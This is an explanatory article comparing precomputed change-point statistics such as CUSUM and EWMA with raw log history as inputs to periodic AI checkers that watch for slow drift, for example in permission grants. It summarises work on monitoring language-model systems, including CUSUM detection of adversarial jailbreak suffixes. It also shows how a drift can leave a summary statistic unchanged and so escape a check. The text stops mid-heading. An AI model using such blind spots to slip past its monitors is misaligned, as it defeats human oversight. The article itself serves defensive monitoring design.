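# Precomputed change-point statistics or raw history as input to AI checkers that look for slow drift

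## What a periodic AI checker needs in order to see slow drift

In system monitoring, drift is a lasting change in how a measured quantity behaves. For example, a sensor might read a little higher each month, or an office might grant slightly more access rights every week. Statistical tests for such changes are about a century old, and language models now do some of the same work. In a periodic AI checker, a scheduler starts a model at intervals, asks it a question such as "does this system still grant permissions at a normal rate?", collects a verdict and ends the run. Slow drift is hard for such a checker to detect because it appears only when data from different times are compared, and a model that starts afresh each run has only the information it is given for that run.

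A designer can give the checker information about the past in two main ways. Fixed code can run a statistical test over the history beforehand and pass the checker the result, called a precomputed statistic. Or the checker can search the raw history, meaning the stored individual records before any summary. Which input works better is unsettled, and the answer depends on what the checker has to notice.

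### The memoryless checker

A checker is memoryless if it keeps nothing between runs except what is stored outside the model and given back to it as input. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for AI agents to report what they are doing, covers agents that exist for a single invocation and lose any state that spans several invocations. To address this, the protocol has a persistent component, such as the hosting platform, report on their behalf.

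A designer may want an AI system to forget. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI systems can do useful work of any difficulty as services that "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He argued that a system built for short episodes does not need the open-ended goals that would make self-preservation or gathering resources useful to it. He also noted that memory is a distinct physical part of a digital system, so developers can separate performance in one episode from learning that accumulates over many, and can limit what a system retains by restarting it from a saved checkpoint.

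Drexler's argument about AI services in general applies fairly directly to checkers. A checker's task is limited to one question, its time to one run, and its access to what that run receives. A wrong conclusion on Monday can affect Tuesday's verdict only if someone stores it and includes it in Tuesday's input. An engineer who doubts Tuesday's verdict can run the same model on the same input again and compare the results.

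The bound on information also has a drawback, which follows from the same property. As Drexler put it, information missing from a system's inputs will also be missing from its state and outputs. Two recent experiments give an idea of how much a check can lose this way.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose individual steps are all permitted but add up to something the user ruled out. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. A monitor that tracked where each file came from caught 69 of 80 such violations with its stored state and 16 without it. This shows that most of the evidence lay in the earlier steps. The result has no bearing on how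 well language models reason, because the monitor was ordinary code and the cases were scripted variants of 16 templates.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) varied how much of their history agents could keep. With a window of 16 items, the baseline run got all 64 steps right and always had the items it needed. Across smaller windows, the proportion retained predicted accuracy on two kinds of task, one of which was a stepwise sum, which is similar to tracking drift.

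### Conditions that never finish

Most tasks that people give to software agents end. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which sets out a formal language for such agents, requires an agent to drop any goal it believes it has achieved. A maintenance condition, by contrast, is a state that must continue to hold, so it is never completed. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a thermostat, which must keep a room at the right temperature after reaching it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls such constraints "invariant goals", and its standard example is a self-driving car that must never collide with anything.

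A periodic checker reports on an ongoing condition through separate runs, each of which ends. Thirty runs in a row can each correctly report that nothing is wrong that day while the condition gradually worsens.

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a certain level. Under a reactive maintenance goal, the robot refuels after the level has fallen too low, while under a proactive one it acts to prevent that. A checker that compares today's reading with a fixed limit can support only reactive maintenance. To support proactive maintenance, it needs more than one reading so that it can estimate where the readings are heading.

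### A daily count of permission grants

Suppose a company's access system logs every permission grant, in which one account gives another the right to read, change or run something. A checker runs once a day, and the maintenance condition is that the system keeps granting permissions at its normal rate. Over the first 30 days, the daily count has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two days in three fall between 90 and 110. These figures are the *baseline*, the period or distribution that counts as normal and that the checker measures change against.

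From day 31 the mean rises by 0.5 a day. This rise is the *drift*, and day 31 is the *change point*, when the data begin to depart from the baseline. The cause might be harmless, such as a growing staff, or it might be a slow spread of access that nobody decided on, so somebody should look into it. By the end of day 60 the system has issued about 230 more grants than it would have at the baseline rate.

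The simplest checker receives today's count and a limit of 130, which is three standard deviations above the baseline mean. This is half of a Shewhart control chart, a 1920s design with an upper and a lower limit. NIST's *What is a Sequential Sampling Plan?*, a section of the US standards institute's statistics handbook that also covers control charts, notes that a Shewhart decision "depends solely on the most recent measurement", apart from the limits themselves. The limit of 130 is therefore the checker's only information about past counts.

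A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. If the counts vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a baseline day exceeds 130 with probability 0.00135. The *average run length* is the mean number of observations before a test alarms, so when nothing has changed, it is the mean time to a false alarm. For a check that treats each day separately, NIST gives this as one divided by the daily probability, here 1/0.00135, or about 741 days. Most security teams would be glad to have only one false alarm in roughly two years, although real counts tend to be skewed upward, which would make false alarms somewhat more frequent.

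The price is *detection delay*, the time from the change point to the alarm. The same normal assumption gives these figures for the drift in the example:

| Day | Mean count | Chance of an alarm that day | Chance of at least one alarm since day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 100.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 105 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50 | 110 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 60 | 115 | 6.7% | 46% |
| 70 | 120 | 15.9% | 84% |

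Thirty days into the rise, the mean is 115 and the chance of an alarm that day is about 6.7%. Although the daily chances add up, the check has more likely than not raised no alarm by the end of day 60. On average, its alarm comes about 30 days after the change point.

Lowering the limit to 120 raises the chance of an alarm on day 60 to about 31%, but false alarms then occur every 44 days on average instead of every 741. Every detector has this tradeoff between false alarms and delay. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) treats controlling false alarms and keeping the delay short as competing objectives, and measures the delay only over cases in which the detector had not already alarmed before the change. According to *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020), the usual procedure is to fix an acceptable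 average run length first and then make the delay as short as possible.

A more capable model would not get much more out of the single reading either. The typical count on day 60 is about 115, but counts at least that high also occur on about two baseline days a month, so a checker that sees only that count has little reason to flag it. Adding the previous day's count barely helps, because the expected difference between the two days is 0.5, while chance alone moves the difference by about 14.

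The drift is easier to see in a week of history. The counts for days 54 to 60 average about 113.5 under the drift. Under the baseline, a seven-day average has a standard deviation of 3.8, because high and low days partly cancel. The week's average is therefore about 3.6 standard deviations above the baseline, further out than the limit of 130 is for a single day.

Single readings are weak only at detecting small changes. For a chart with limits three standard deviations on either side, NIST gives the average wait for an alarm after a sudden, lasting jump. In the example's units, the wait is 155 days for a jump to 105, 44 days for a jump to 110 and two days for a jump to 130. Field data show the same weakness. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared a Shewhart chart with one that accumulates evidence, using escalator maintenance records in which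 both the times between faults and the repair times had become shorter. By the 16th observation, the accumulating chart had enough evidence to raise an alarm even at a setting that allowed one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised no alarm, even at a setting that allowed one in 50.

### What the checker receives

With a precomputed statistic, fixed code reads the whole series before the run starts and gives the checker a few lines of results. The example record below is for day 60 and sets every count to its expected value to keep the arithmetic simple. The test is a CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the amounts by which the counts exceed the baseline mean plus an allowance. The total never falls below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

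```
quantity:         permission grants per day
baseline:         mean 100, standard deviation 10 (days 1-30)
test:             upward CUSUM, allowance 5, threshold 50
count, day 60:    115
accumulated sum:  105
status:           ALARM since day 54
sum last at zero: day 40
```

With the trend already found, the checker only has to decide what the alarm means for the condition and whether anything in its instructions, such as a planned round of hiring, explains the alarm.

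With raw history, the checker receives no finding at all. It gets a description of a tool and of the store behind the tool:

```
tool:    query_log(filter, from_day, to_day, group_by)
store:   permission grants, days 1-60, about 6,200 records
fields:  time, granting account, receiving account,
         permission, resource
```

The model then has to choose which data to retrieve. It might fetch 60 daily totals, list the accounts that received the most rights in the past week, or read single records. *RIVA* (2026) describes language-model agents that work this way on configuration drift, a mismatch between live cloud infrastructure and its written specification. These agents alternate between reasoning in text and calling tools that fetch a resource's state or measurements. Their problem is easier in one respect, because the specification defines what is correct and they can find a mismatch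 by checking only the current state. The permission count has no specification, so the model can only judge what is normal from past data.

The two inputs can rest on the same facts, which raises the question of how much the form matters. A study by Hossain and colleagues offers a rough parallel, with people instead of models. Eighty volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. Those who saw a bare prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% with exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a full chronological log, and 24.2% when the relevant steps from those same facts were joined into one statement of the consequence. Most of the reduction came from having the evidence at all. Assembling it lowered the rate by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval ran from a reduction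 of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, assembly made no difference, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 in each group.

A designer can give the checker precomputed change-point statistics, raw history, or both. The choice depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether a language model can find a slow trend in raw records when the day-to-day noise is twenty times the daily rise. The second is which drifts a fixed test will miss because its drift model, the assumptions about what will change and in what direction, size and shape, is wrong. The third is which input is harder to manipulate for someone who wants to hide the drift. The fourth is which input leads to a verdict that an auditor can more easily retrace and check months later.

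## The case for precomputed statistics

The argument for giving the checker a precomputed statistic comes from industrial quality control, where engineers have looked for small changes in noisy measurements since the 1920s. People trained in that tradition treat deciding whether a series has changed as a calculation. Fixed code can run it on every new observation with very little compute and a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. The language model then works out what the change means, which no formula covers.

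### Four tests on the permission counts

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality in the American telephone industry, separated common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a particular origin that someone can find. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2001), an article in *The Lancet*, applies industry's approach to variation to six medical cases, including two that come up below. Shewhart's chart is a rule for telling the two sorts of variation apart. With x_t for the count on day t, it raises an alarm when

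```
x_t > mean + 3 * sd    or    x_t < mean - 3 * sd
```

For the permission counts the limits are 130 and 70, and the single-reading check uses only the upper one.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the deviations up instead. His test is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

```
S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - mean - k),    S_0 = 0
alarm when S_t > h
```

Here S_(t-1) is yesterday's sum, k is the allowance, also called the slack, and h is the threshold. The slack stops ordinary scatter from piling up, because an average baseline day pulls the sum down by k. With k = 5 and h = 50, and with every count at its expected value, the rise that starts on day 31 gives these figures:

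| Day | Count | Count minus mean minus k | Accumulated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 100.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 105.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 107.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 110 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 53 | 111.5 | 6.5 | 45.5 |
| 54 | 112 | 7 | 52.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes 24 days into the rise, when the mean has gone up by 12. A single count of 112 is unremarkable, since about one baseline day in nine has a count at least that high.

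Real counts scatter around this path, so the alarm may come some days earlier or later. The chance of an alarm by day 54 is still better than even, because the sum is never lower than the plain total of the last 14 daily terms, and that total is as likely to be above 52.5 as below it. The single-reading check has only about a 26% chance of raising an alarm by then.

The floor at zero keeps quiet days from delaying a later alarm. Without it, the 30 quiet baseline days would have taken the sum down to −150, and the rise would have had to make up that deficit first, so the alarm would have come on day 70. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, warn against methods that "build up credit" in this way and so become less sensitive to recent changes.

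The CUSUM also supplies the memory that the checker lacks. Each point on a CUSUM chart uses every measurement up to the present, according to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page of statistical software documentation. But the code needs only yesterday's sum and today's count to compute today's sum, so an operator could delete all the earlier counts without affecting the test. The sum is stored in a file outside the model, where the next run of the checker can read it.

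The slack is half the shift that the designer wants to find, so a slack of 5 suits a test that tells a mean of 100 from a mean of 110. The log ratio for each count is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under a mean of 110 to its probability under a mean of 100. For normal data with a standard deviation of 10, this is (x_t − 105)/10, which is the CUSUM's daily term divided by ten. A sum of 50 therefore means that the counts since the sum was last zero are e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the higher mean. Spiegelhalter and colleagues write the test in terms of log ratios. Their hospital version looks for a shift of two standard deviations, with a warning when the summed log ratio reaches 3 and an alarm at 5.

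S. W. Roberts described a different way to carry the past forward in 1959. His exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new count into a running level:

```
E_t = w * x_t + (1 - w) * E_(t-1),    E_0 = mean
alarm when E_t > mean + L * sd * sqrt(w / (2 - w))
```

With w = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and a count from ten days ago about 2%. With L = 3, the limit is 110, and on the noise-free path the EWMA passes it on day 54, the same day as the CUSUM. An EWMA is perhaps easier to read. Its value of 113 on day 60 is a slightly delayed estimate of the current daily rate, whereas the CUSUM's value of 105 that day measures evidence rather than a number of grants.

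The Page-Hinkley test takes its second name from David Hinkley, who published on the problem in 1971. In the form common in data-stream software, it compares each count with the average of all counts so far:

```
m_t = m_(t-1) + x_t - average(x_1 ... x_t) - k,    m_0 = 0
alarm when m_t - min(m_0 ... m_t) > h
```

If the fixed baseline mean replaces the running average, this statistic becomes the CUSUM, because subtracting the lowest value so far has the same effect as the floor at zero. With the running average, the designer doesn't have to choose a baseline period, but the average rises with the drift, which delays the alarm. With the same k and h, the alarm comes on day 59, when the average has reached 103.7, instead of on day 54.

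| Test | Stored from day to day | Alarm on the noise-free path |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | nothing except the limits | day 91 |
| CUSUM | the sum | day 54 |
| EWMA | the running level | day 54 |
| Page-Hinkley | the running average, the sum and its lowest value | day 59 |

The table slightly understates the Shewhart chart's performance because it leaves out noise, which can push a count over the limit early. With noise, the chart's alarm comes around day 60 on average.

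### How often the tests raise false alarms

An early alarm is of little use if the test raises alarms constantly, so the comparison has to include average run lengths. The standard figures assume independent, normally distributed data and a sudden, lasting shift of one standard deviation, which in the example is a jump from 100 to 110 grants a day.

| Test | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean time to an alarm after the shift |
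|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, both limits | 370 | 44 |
| Shewhart chart, upper limit only | 741 | 44 |
| CUSUM in both directions | 465 | 10.4 |
| CUSUM, upward only | about 930 | 10.4 |

*Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the spreadsheet statistics add-in maker SigmaXL, derives the 370 as one divided by twice 0.00135. The 465 and 10.4 are for a CUSUM with the same settings as in the example, a slack of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five, and with two sums, one to detect rises and one to detect falls. SigmaXL and JMP both calculate these values as 465.44 and 10.38.

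The permission check looks only for rises. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) derives two-sided run lengths from one-sided ones by adding the false-alarm rates of the two halves. Each half alone therefore has half the combined rate, or one false alarm in about 930 days. The proper comparison for the running example is between the second and fourth rows. The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-reading check and finds the shift about four times sooner.

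Starting a CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero makes it detect a shift sooner. In SigmaXL's figures, this head start cuts the average wait after a shift from 10.38 observations to 6.35, but also cuts the time between false alarms from 465 to 430. The head start is useful after a repair. A security team that believes it has stopped the spread of access can reset the sum to 25, so that the alarm returns quickly if it is wrong.

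All these figures assume that the baseline mean and standard deviation are known, but thirty days of data give only estimates of them. The average of 30 counts has a standard error of about 1.8. By David Siegmund's common approximation, if the true baseline mean is 101.8 and the code uses 100, false alarms come about every 220 days instead of every 930. If the true mean is 98.2, they come about every 4,900 days, and the test is slower to detect a real rise. A designer who quotes "one false alarm in 930 days" should have a longer baseline than the example's thirty days.

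The drift in the example is also gradual, and JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for gradual drift as well as for small shifts. Designers can use Knoth's (2024) R package, *Statistical Process Control*, to calculate run lengths when the mean drifts.

Run lengths also support the argument against letting a model inspect the history by eye every day. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, point out that even someone who performs exactly as expected will eventually look odd if tested often enough. A check with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day raises one every 100 days on average. The run length of a CUSUM already allows for the repeated looks, because it describes the whole sequence of days. When a model decides afresh each day whether a graph looks worrying, its run length is unknown until somebody measures it.

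### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Two theorems support choosing the CUSUM over other rules. In 1971, Gary Lorden posed the problem of finding the alarm rule with the shortest worst-case delay among all those whose mean time to a false alarm is at least some number γ. The worst-case delay is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful run of earlier data.

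Lorden proved that as γ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches log γ / I, and that the CUSUM achieves it. Here I is the average evidence from one observation after the change, measured as the log ratio described above. For a shift of d standard deviations in normal data, I = d²/2. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that for any γ, not just large ones, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule when its threshold is set so that the mean time to a false alarm is exactly γ.

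Both results assume that the observations are independent and that they switch suddenly and permanently from one known distribution to another.

The formula is useful for planning. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5, so doubling the time between false alarms adds only log 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 days, to the delay. Halving the shift cuts I to a quarter of its value and makes the delay roughly four times as long for any checker.

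A language model that reads the daily counts and decides when to raise an alarm is itself an alarm rule, so under Lorden's criterion and assumptions it can at best match the CUSUM, which takes only a line of arithmetic, however capable the model is. But the theorem covers only rules that use the same numbers, and a model that can also read who granted what to whom has information that the CUSUM does not use. The theorem also assumes a sudden change, while the rise in the example is gradual, so the CUSUM is a good test for it but not provably the best one.

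### Sequential tests on language-model systems

Several recent papers apply these methods to language models. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes the general case. A deployed model has a long series of interactions that depend on one another, and its behaviour can shift with a model update, a new set of users or a change in the documents it retrieves. Xie proposes that operators reduce each interaction to a score, such as a measure of calibration or safety, estimate how the score normally behaves, and run a sequential test on it. The test raises an alarm when a detection statistic first passes a bound, which operators set to control false alarms. This is a position paper with no experiments, but it identifies the step on which the rest of the method depends, which is turning a rich record into a number worth monitoring.

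In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) carried out that step for a group of five agents that learn by asking each other questions. They converted the agents' answers to 50 questions into vectors, compared the vectors over time, and compressed the state of the whole group into one number per step. They then put Shewhart limits around that number. In one run, an agent started replying with a fixed phrase instead of an answer at step 400, and within ten steps it was doing so up to 75% of the time. The group's number shifted sharply and crossed the limits several times in a row. When a change was spread over 800 steps, the number mostly stayed within the limits, because they were calculated from the latest 200 steps and moved along with it. The permission example keeps its baseline fixed at days 1 to 30 for that reason, although a fixed baseline has its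 own problems when normal behaviour changes.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a system with the same division of labour as the proposed checker. The system looks for strings that attackers append to a prompt to get past a model's safety training. It runs a one-sided CUSUM on the model's uncertainty about each next token (a word or part of a word). The baseline comes from the fixed system prompt and uses the median and the typical distance from it, because a few odd values distort these less than the mean and standard deviation. One test added a second, more expensive AI model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The pipeline ran the CUSUM on every prompt and called the classifier only when the sum got high enough. On mostly harmless traffic, this saved 17 to 22% of the classifier calls,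 and detection stayed as good as with the classifier alone.

The test also estimates where the change began, by taking the first token after the sum was last at zero. On one model, 79.6% of alarms fell inside the attacker's string, compared with 17 to 46% for methods that averaged over windows of text. These results concern changes within a single prompt, so they are evidence about the mechanism but not about drift over months.

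*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) studies a case closer to slow deterioration. Its method monitors a small question-answering model using scarce human-labelled answers and additional labels from a second model. From step 200, the test data included questions that the small model could not answer. With one of the labelling models, the average alarm came at around step 519, or 498 when the procedure tuned its own settings. Both are about 300 steps after the change, which shows that a test with controlled false alarms can still be slow.

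### Shipman and Bristol

A running sum of deaths might have saved many of Harold Shipman's patients. Shipman, an English family doctor, killed more than 200 of them between 1975 and 1998, and the police caught him only because he had badly forged a will. The public inquiry asked whether anyone could have noticed earlier from the number of deaths.

Spiegelhalter, Kinsman, Grigg and Treasure addressed this question in 2003 with what they called risk-adjusted sequential tests, applied in retrospect to Shipman's patients, to children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and to adult heart surgery. Risk adjustment replaces the single baseline mean with an expected outcome for each patient. *Debate*, a paper on how to monitor surgical performance, gives the scoring rule for a CUSUM of this type. Let p be a patient's expected probability of death and R the increase in the odds of death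 that the test should find. Then

```
score = log(R / (1 - p + R*p))    if the patient dies
score = log(1 / (1 - p + R*p))    if the patient survives
```

With R = 2, if a patient's risk of death was 5%, a death adds 0.64 to the sum and a survival subtracts 0.05. If the risk was 50%, a death adds only 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41. Taking on difficult cases therefore does not by itself push a surgeon's sum towards an alarm.

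Spiegelhalter and Best report that a version of the CUSUM, applied to the Shipman deaths, could in theory have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest and before most of the killings. Independent work supports the idea that the counts alone contained the evidence. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman signed with those of other local doctors and estimated an excess of 175 women and 49 men aged 65 or over. A year later the inquiry examined individual cases and confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the age group.

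The date of 1985 depends heavily on hindsight, however. No one could have run the test then, because mortality rates for individual family doctors had never been available. The underlying records existed, but in separate places. When a team at Imperial College London later linked routine datasets to obtain these rates, it could go back only to 1993. Bristol is a clearer example of neglected data. For the Bristol inquiry, Spiegelhalter (1999) reviewed several sources on the unit's operations and deaths between 1984 and March 1995, and compared its results with those of other specialist centres.

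Shipman was also chosen for analysis in hindsight. The Imperial team ran CUSUMs on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, and 12 signalled, including Shipman. The researchers investigated the other 11 and found that a substantial share of the deaths had occurred in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, so the same proportion would have meant roughly 320 signals over the seven years. The test did very well at narrowing 1,009 doctors to 12, but it could not distinguish a murderer from doctors with many frail patients. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend it as a screening tool, with a cautious investigation in several stages after each signal.

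England's healthcare regulator built a system like this in 2007. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that it could scan around 200,000 CUSUMs at a time, one for each combination of about 1,200 patient groups and 160 hospital trusts. With so many tests running, the designers accepted some false alarms but aimed to keep them below 10% of all alarms. The system produced 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. Staff checked each for quirks in how the hospital recorded its data, or for a mix of patients that the risk adjustment had not captured, and then took up 42 of them with the trusts. Some of the other 43 may have been real changes in the recorded numbers with ordinary explanations, so these figures don't give a statistical false-alarm rate.

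One trust, Mid Staffordshire, repeatedly triggered alerts for several kinds of patients from mid-2007 and kept attributing the alerts to coding problems. Their repetition made that explanation hard to keep accepting. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and concluded that there had been sustained excess mortality.

### The record that the checker receives

A language model could take over part of the work that the regulator's staff did with each alert. For that it needs more than the word "alarm". A fuller version of the day-60 record shown earlier might look like this:

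```
quantity:         permission grants per day
statistic:        upward CUSUM, 105 on day 60
threshold:        50, first passed on day 54
slack:            5
baseline:         days 1-30, mean 100, standard deviation 10
estimated start:  day 41
data coverage:    60 of 60 days complete
false alarms:     one in about 930 days; 1 series monitored
code version:     drift-check 1.4.2
```

The statistic and the threshold together show how strong the evidence is, which an alarm alone does not. Sums of 52 and 105 both trigger an alarm, but the second is very hard to attribute to chance. Including the baseline period lets the checker check whether days 1 to 30 were a sensible choice of normal. If they fell in a holiday month, the later rise may be a return to ordinary business.

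The estimated start is the first observation after the sum was last at zero, which is the rule Alshaalan and Rodrigues use. Here the estimate is day 41, although the rise began on day 31, because the slack offset the first ten days of the rise. A checker looking for the cause of a gradual drift should therefore also search some way before the estimated date.

Reporting data coverage guards against serious failures caused by missing data. If the log collector breaks on day 54 and the code records a count of zero, the sum drops from 45.5 to zero and the alarm comes on day 60 instead of day 54. A line reading "59 of 60 days complete" would at least give the checker a reason to distrust the lack of an alarm. The false-alarm line matters because companies rarely monitor just one series. With 300 series, there would be a false alarm about every three days. The code version lets someone recompute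 the number later.

Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch database, sells something similar for AI agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Its tool takes a series and returns a short list of events, each with a type (such as a step, a trend or a spike), a location and a significance. Elastic argues that the agents reason well enough and are limited mainly by the information their tools provide, but that a tool that reported every small fluctuation would clutter the text the agent works from. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The method also differs from a CUSUM because it divides stored data into segments after the fact and has to reread the data each time.

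With such a record, the checker can assess whether the rise breaches the maintenance condition. By day 60 the company grants about 15% more permissions a day than at the baseline. If the staff list has also grown by 15% over those weeks, that probably explains the rise, and the baseline may need replacing. If the staff has grown by only 3%, most of the rise remains unexplained and a person should look at it. The checker may also have to choose a response. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspension of a feature as options, and the checker can't choose among them from the size of the sum alone.

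The model has little to interpret on a day without an alarm, so the scheduler could skip the call, as in the pipeline of Alshaalan and Rodrigues. For a stable series with one false alarm in 930 days, this would remove nearly all of the model runs. But no model would look at the days when the test should have raised an alarm but didn't.

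## The case for raw history

Supporters of raw history point out that a statistical test misses any change that does not affect the number it measures. Whoever designs a summary chooses which questions it can be used to answer, and other questions can't be answered once the original records are gone. A checker that can search the records can still investigate questions that nobody had in mind when they set up the monitoring.

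### Engineers who store raw events

The argument is common in observability, the part of software engineering that works out what is happening inside a running system from the data it produces. A prominent supporter is Charity Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, which sells a database for such data. Majors (2024) writes in a set of slides: "Monitoring is about known-unknowns, observability is about unknown-unknowns." In the running example, whether today's count exceeds 130 is a known unknown, because someone knew to ask. An unknown unknown would be whether a single account now issues nearly a third of all grants, if nobody had thought to check. Goodrich (2021), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Majors, adds that engineers cannot monitor a complex distributed system for every possible failure.

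*Live Your Best Life With Structured Events*, a post on Majors's blog, charity.wtf, advises engineers to store raw events with as many fields as they like and "without any aggregation at write time". Aggregation at write time means adding up records as they arrive and keeping only the totals. For the permission log, that would leave 60 daily counts, which aren't enough to rebuild the log's roughly 6,200 records of five fields each. If the log is stored raw, anyone can still compute the counts from it.

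Honeycomb has a commercial interest in this advice. charity.wtf's *How many pillars of observability can you fit* contrasts companies that keep each kind of data in a separate database with companies that keep everything in one, and gives Honeycomb as an example of the latter. Elastic also promotes wide events, which put measurements and log data in one record, but it sells the change-point tool for AI agents too, so it profits from both inputs. In a talk hosted by Grafana Labs, another vendor, a speaker on monitoring at SimpliSafe repeated Majors's view that metrics help more with knowing when something goes wrong than with understanding a system, and called it a useful way to think about the subject. Most of this advice is for human engineers who already know that something is wrong, whereas a periodic checker has to search without knowing whether anything is.

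*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about fault diagnosis. It criticizes methods that process the data first and then ask a language model for one answer. An expert forms a hypothesis, looks for evidence and revises the hypothesis, and the paper argues that a single snapshot cannot support this process.

### What a summary can lose

Information theory has a precise version of the argument. Let X be the true state of affairs (normal or drifting), Y the records, and Z any summary that code computes from Y alone. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. The *data-processing inequality* then gives

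```
I(X; Z) <= I(X; Y)
```

Change-point statistics are computed from the records, so they cannot contain more information about the drift than the records do. An ideal checker given the records will therefore do at least as well as one given only the statistics.

The two sides are equal when the summary is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that once a reader has the summary, the remaining detail in the data has the same probabilities whatever the true state is:

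```
P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | Z)
```

Suppose 30 daily counts are independent and normally distributed, with a known standard deviation and an unknown but constant mean. Their average is then sufficient for the mean, so a reader with all 30 counts can estimate the mean no better than a reader with only the average. But if the mean might be changing, the average is no longer sufficient, because a flat series and one that climbs from 90 to 110 can both average 100.

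The likelihood ratio on which the CUSUM rests is sufficient in the same conditional way. If the designer knows the normal distribution P0 and the changed distribution P1, the ratio is

```
L(Y) = P1(Y) / P0(Y)
```

Every possible set of records for which L is 148 is 148 times as probable under the change as under normal conditions, so finding out which set occurred adds nothing to the evidence. Reducing 6,200 records to the single number L would therefore lose nothing that helps to tell P0 from P1. The CUSUM keeps slightly less information, because the start date of the change is unknown and the CUSUM records the ratio only for the date that fits best.

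The guarantee depends on P1 being the change that actually happens. If a different change gives the summary the same distribution as it has under normal conditions, then I(X; Z) is zero and the summary has lost all the relevant information.

The inequality limits what a reader could learn, but a given model may learn far less. *EviRCA* (2026) objects to raw data on these grounds. It describes a system for finding faults from *telemetry*, the measurements, logs and other records that running software produces. Telemetry is bulky and unlike ordinary language, and *EviRCA* argues that having one agent find anomalies, locate the fault and explain it from the raw records is "prohibitively expensive and brittle". Instead, its system uses fixed code to extract short evidence cards, and the language model receives only those cards.

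The raw log is also a summary of what happened. If it has no field for who approved each grant, no query can recover the approver. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests the effect of such gaps by removing parts of an AI agent's telemetry, such as identities or decisions, and measuring which questions about a failure can still be answered. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026), an audit of fault-diagnosis benchmarks, found that changing which kinds of metrics were recorded affected one statistical method's accuracy as much as changing the form of the input did.

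### A drift that leaves the total unchanged

A second version of the running example shows how a summary can lose all sign of drift. Fifty accounts each issue an average of two grants a day, for a total of 100. From day 31, account A17 issues slightly more each day until it reaches 30 on day 60. The other 49 issue correspondingly fewer, so the total stays at 100.

| Day | A17 | Other 49 accounts | Total |
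|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| 37 | 8.5 | 91.5 | 100 |
| 45 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| 60 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The company may have moved routine requests to an automated service account, which would be harmless. Or people may have discovered that A17 grants rights without the usual approval.

If grants arrive independently at each account's average rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total keeps its baseline mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10 after the change. Because the total's distribution does not change, no test on it can detect the drift, and any CUSUM alarm would be due to chance.

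Grouping the grants by account reveals the drift immediately. From day 54 to day 60, A17 issues about 190 grants, compared with 14 in a baseline week. Each of the other accounts issues about ten that week. Even on day 37, A17's expected count is 8.5, and an account with a rate of two a day would issue nine or more on only about one day in 4,200. But with 50 accounts, one of them would reach nine by chance about every 84 days, so a checker searching many groups needs a stricter standard than one examining a single series.

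Running 50 CUSUMs, one per account, would also catch A17, but someone has to choose that grouping beforehand. Apart from the time, the log has four fields (granting account, receiving account, permission and resource), and there are 15 ways to group by one or more of them. The change might be confined to one account's grants of one permission on one resource. Testing every combination would produce a very large number of series, most with too few grants to test well.

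### How a checker searches the records

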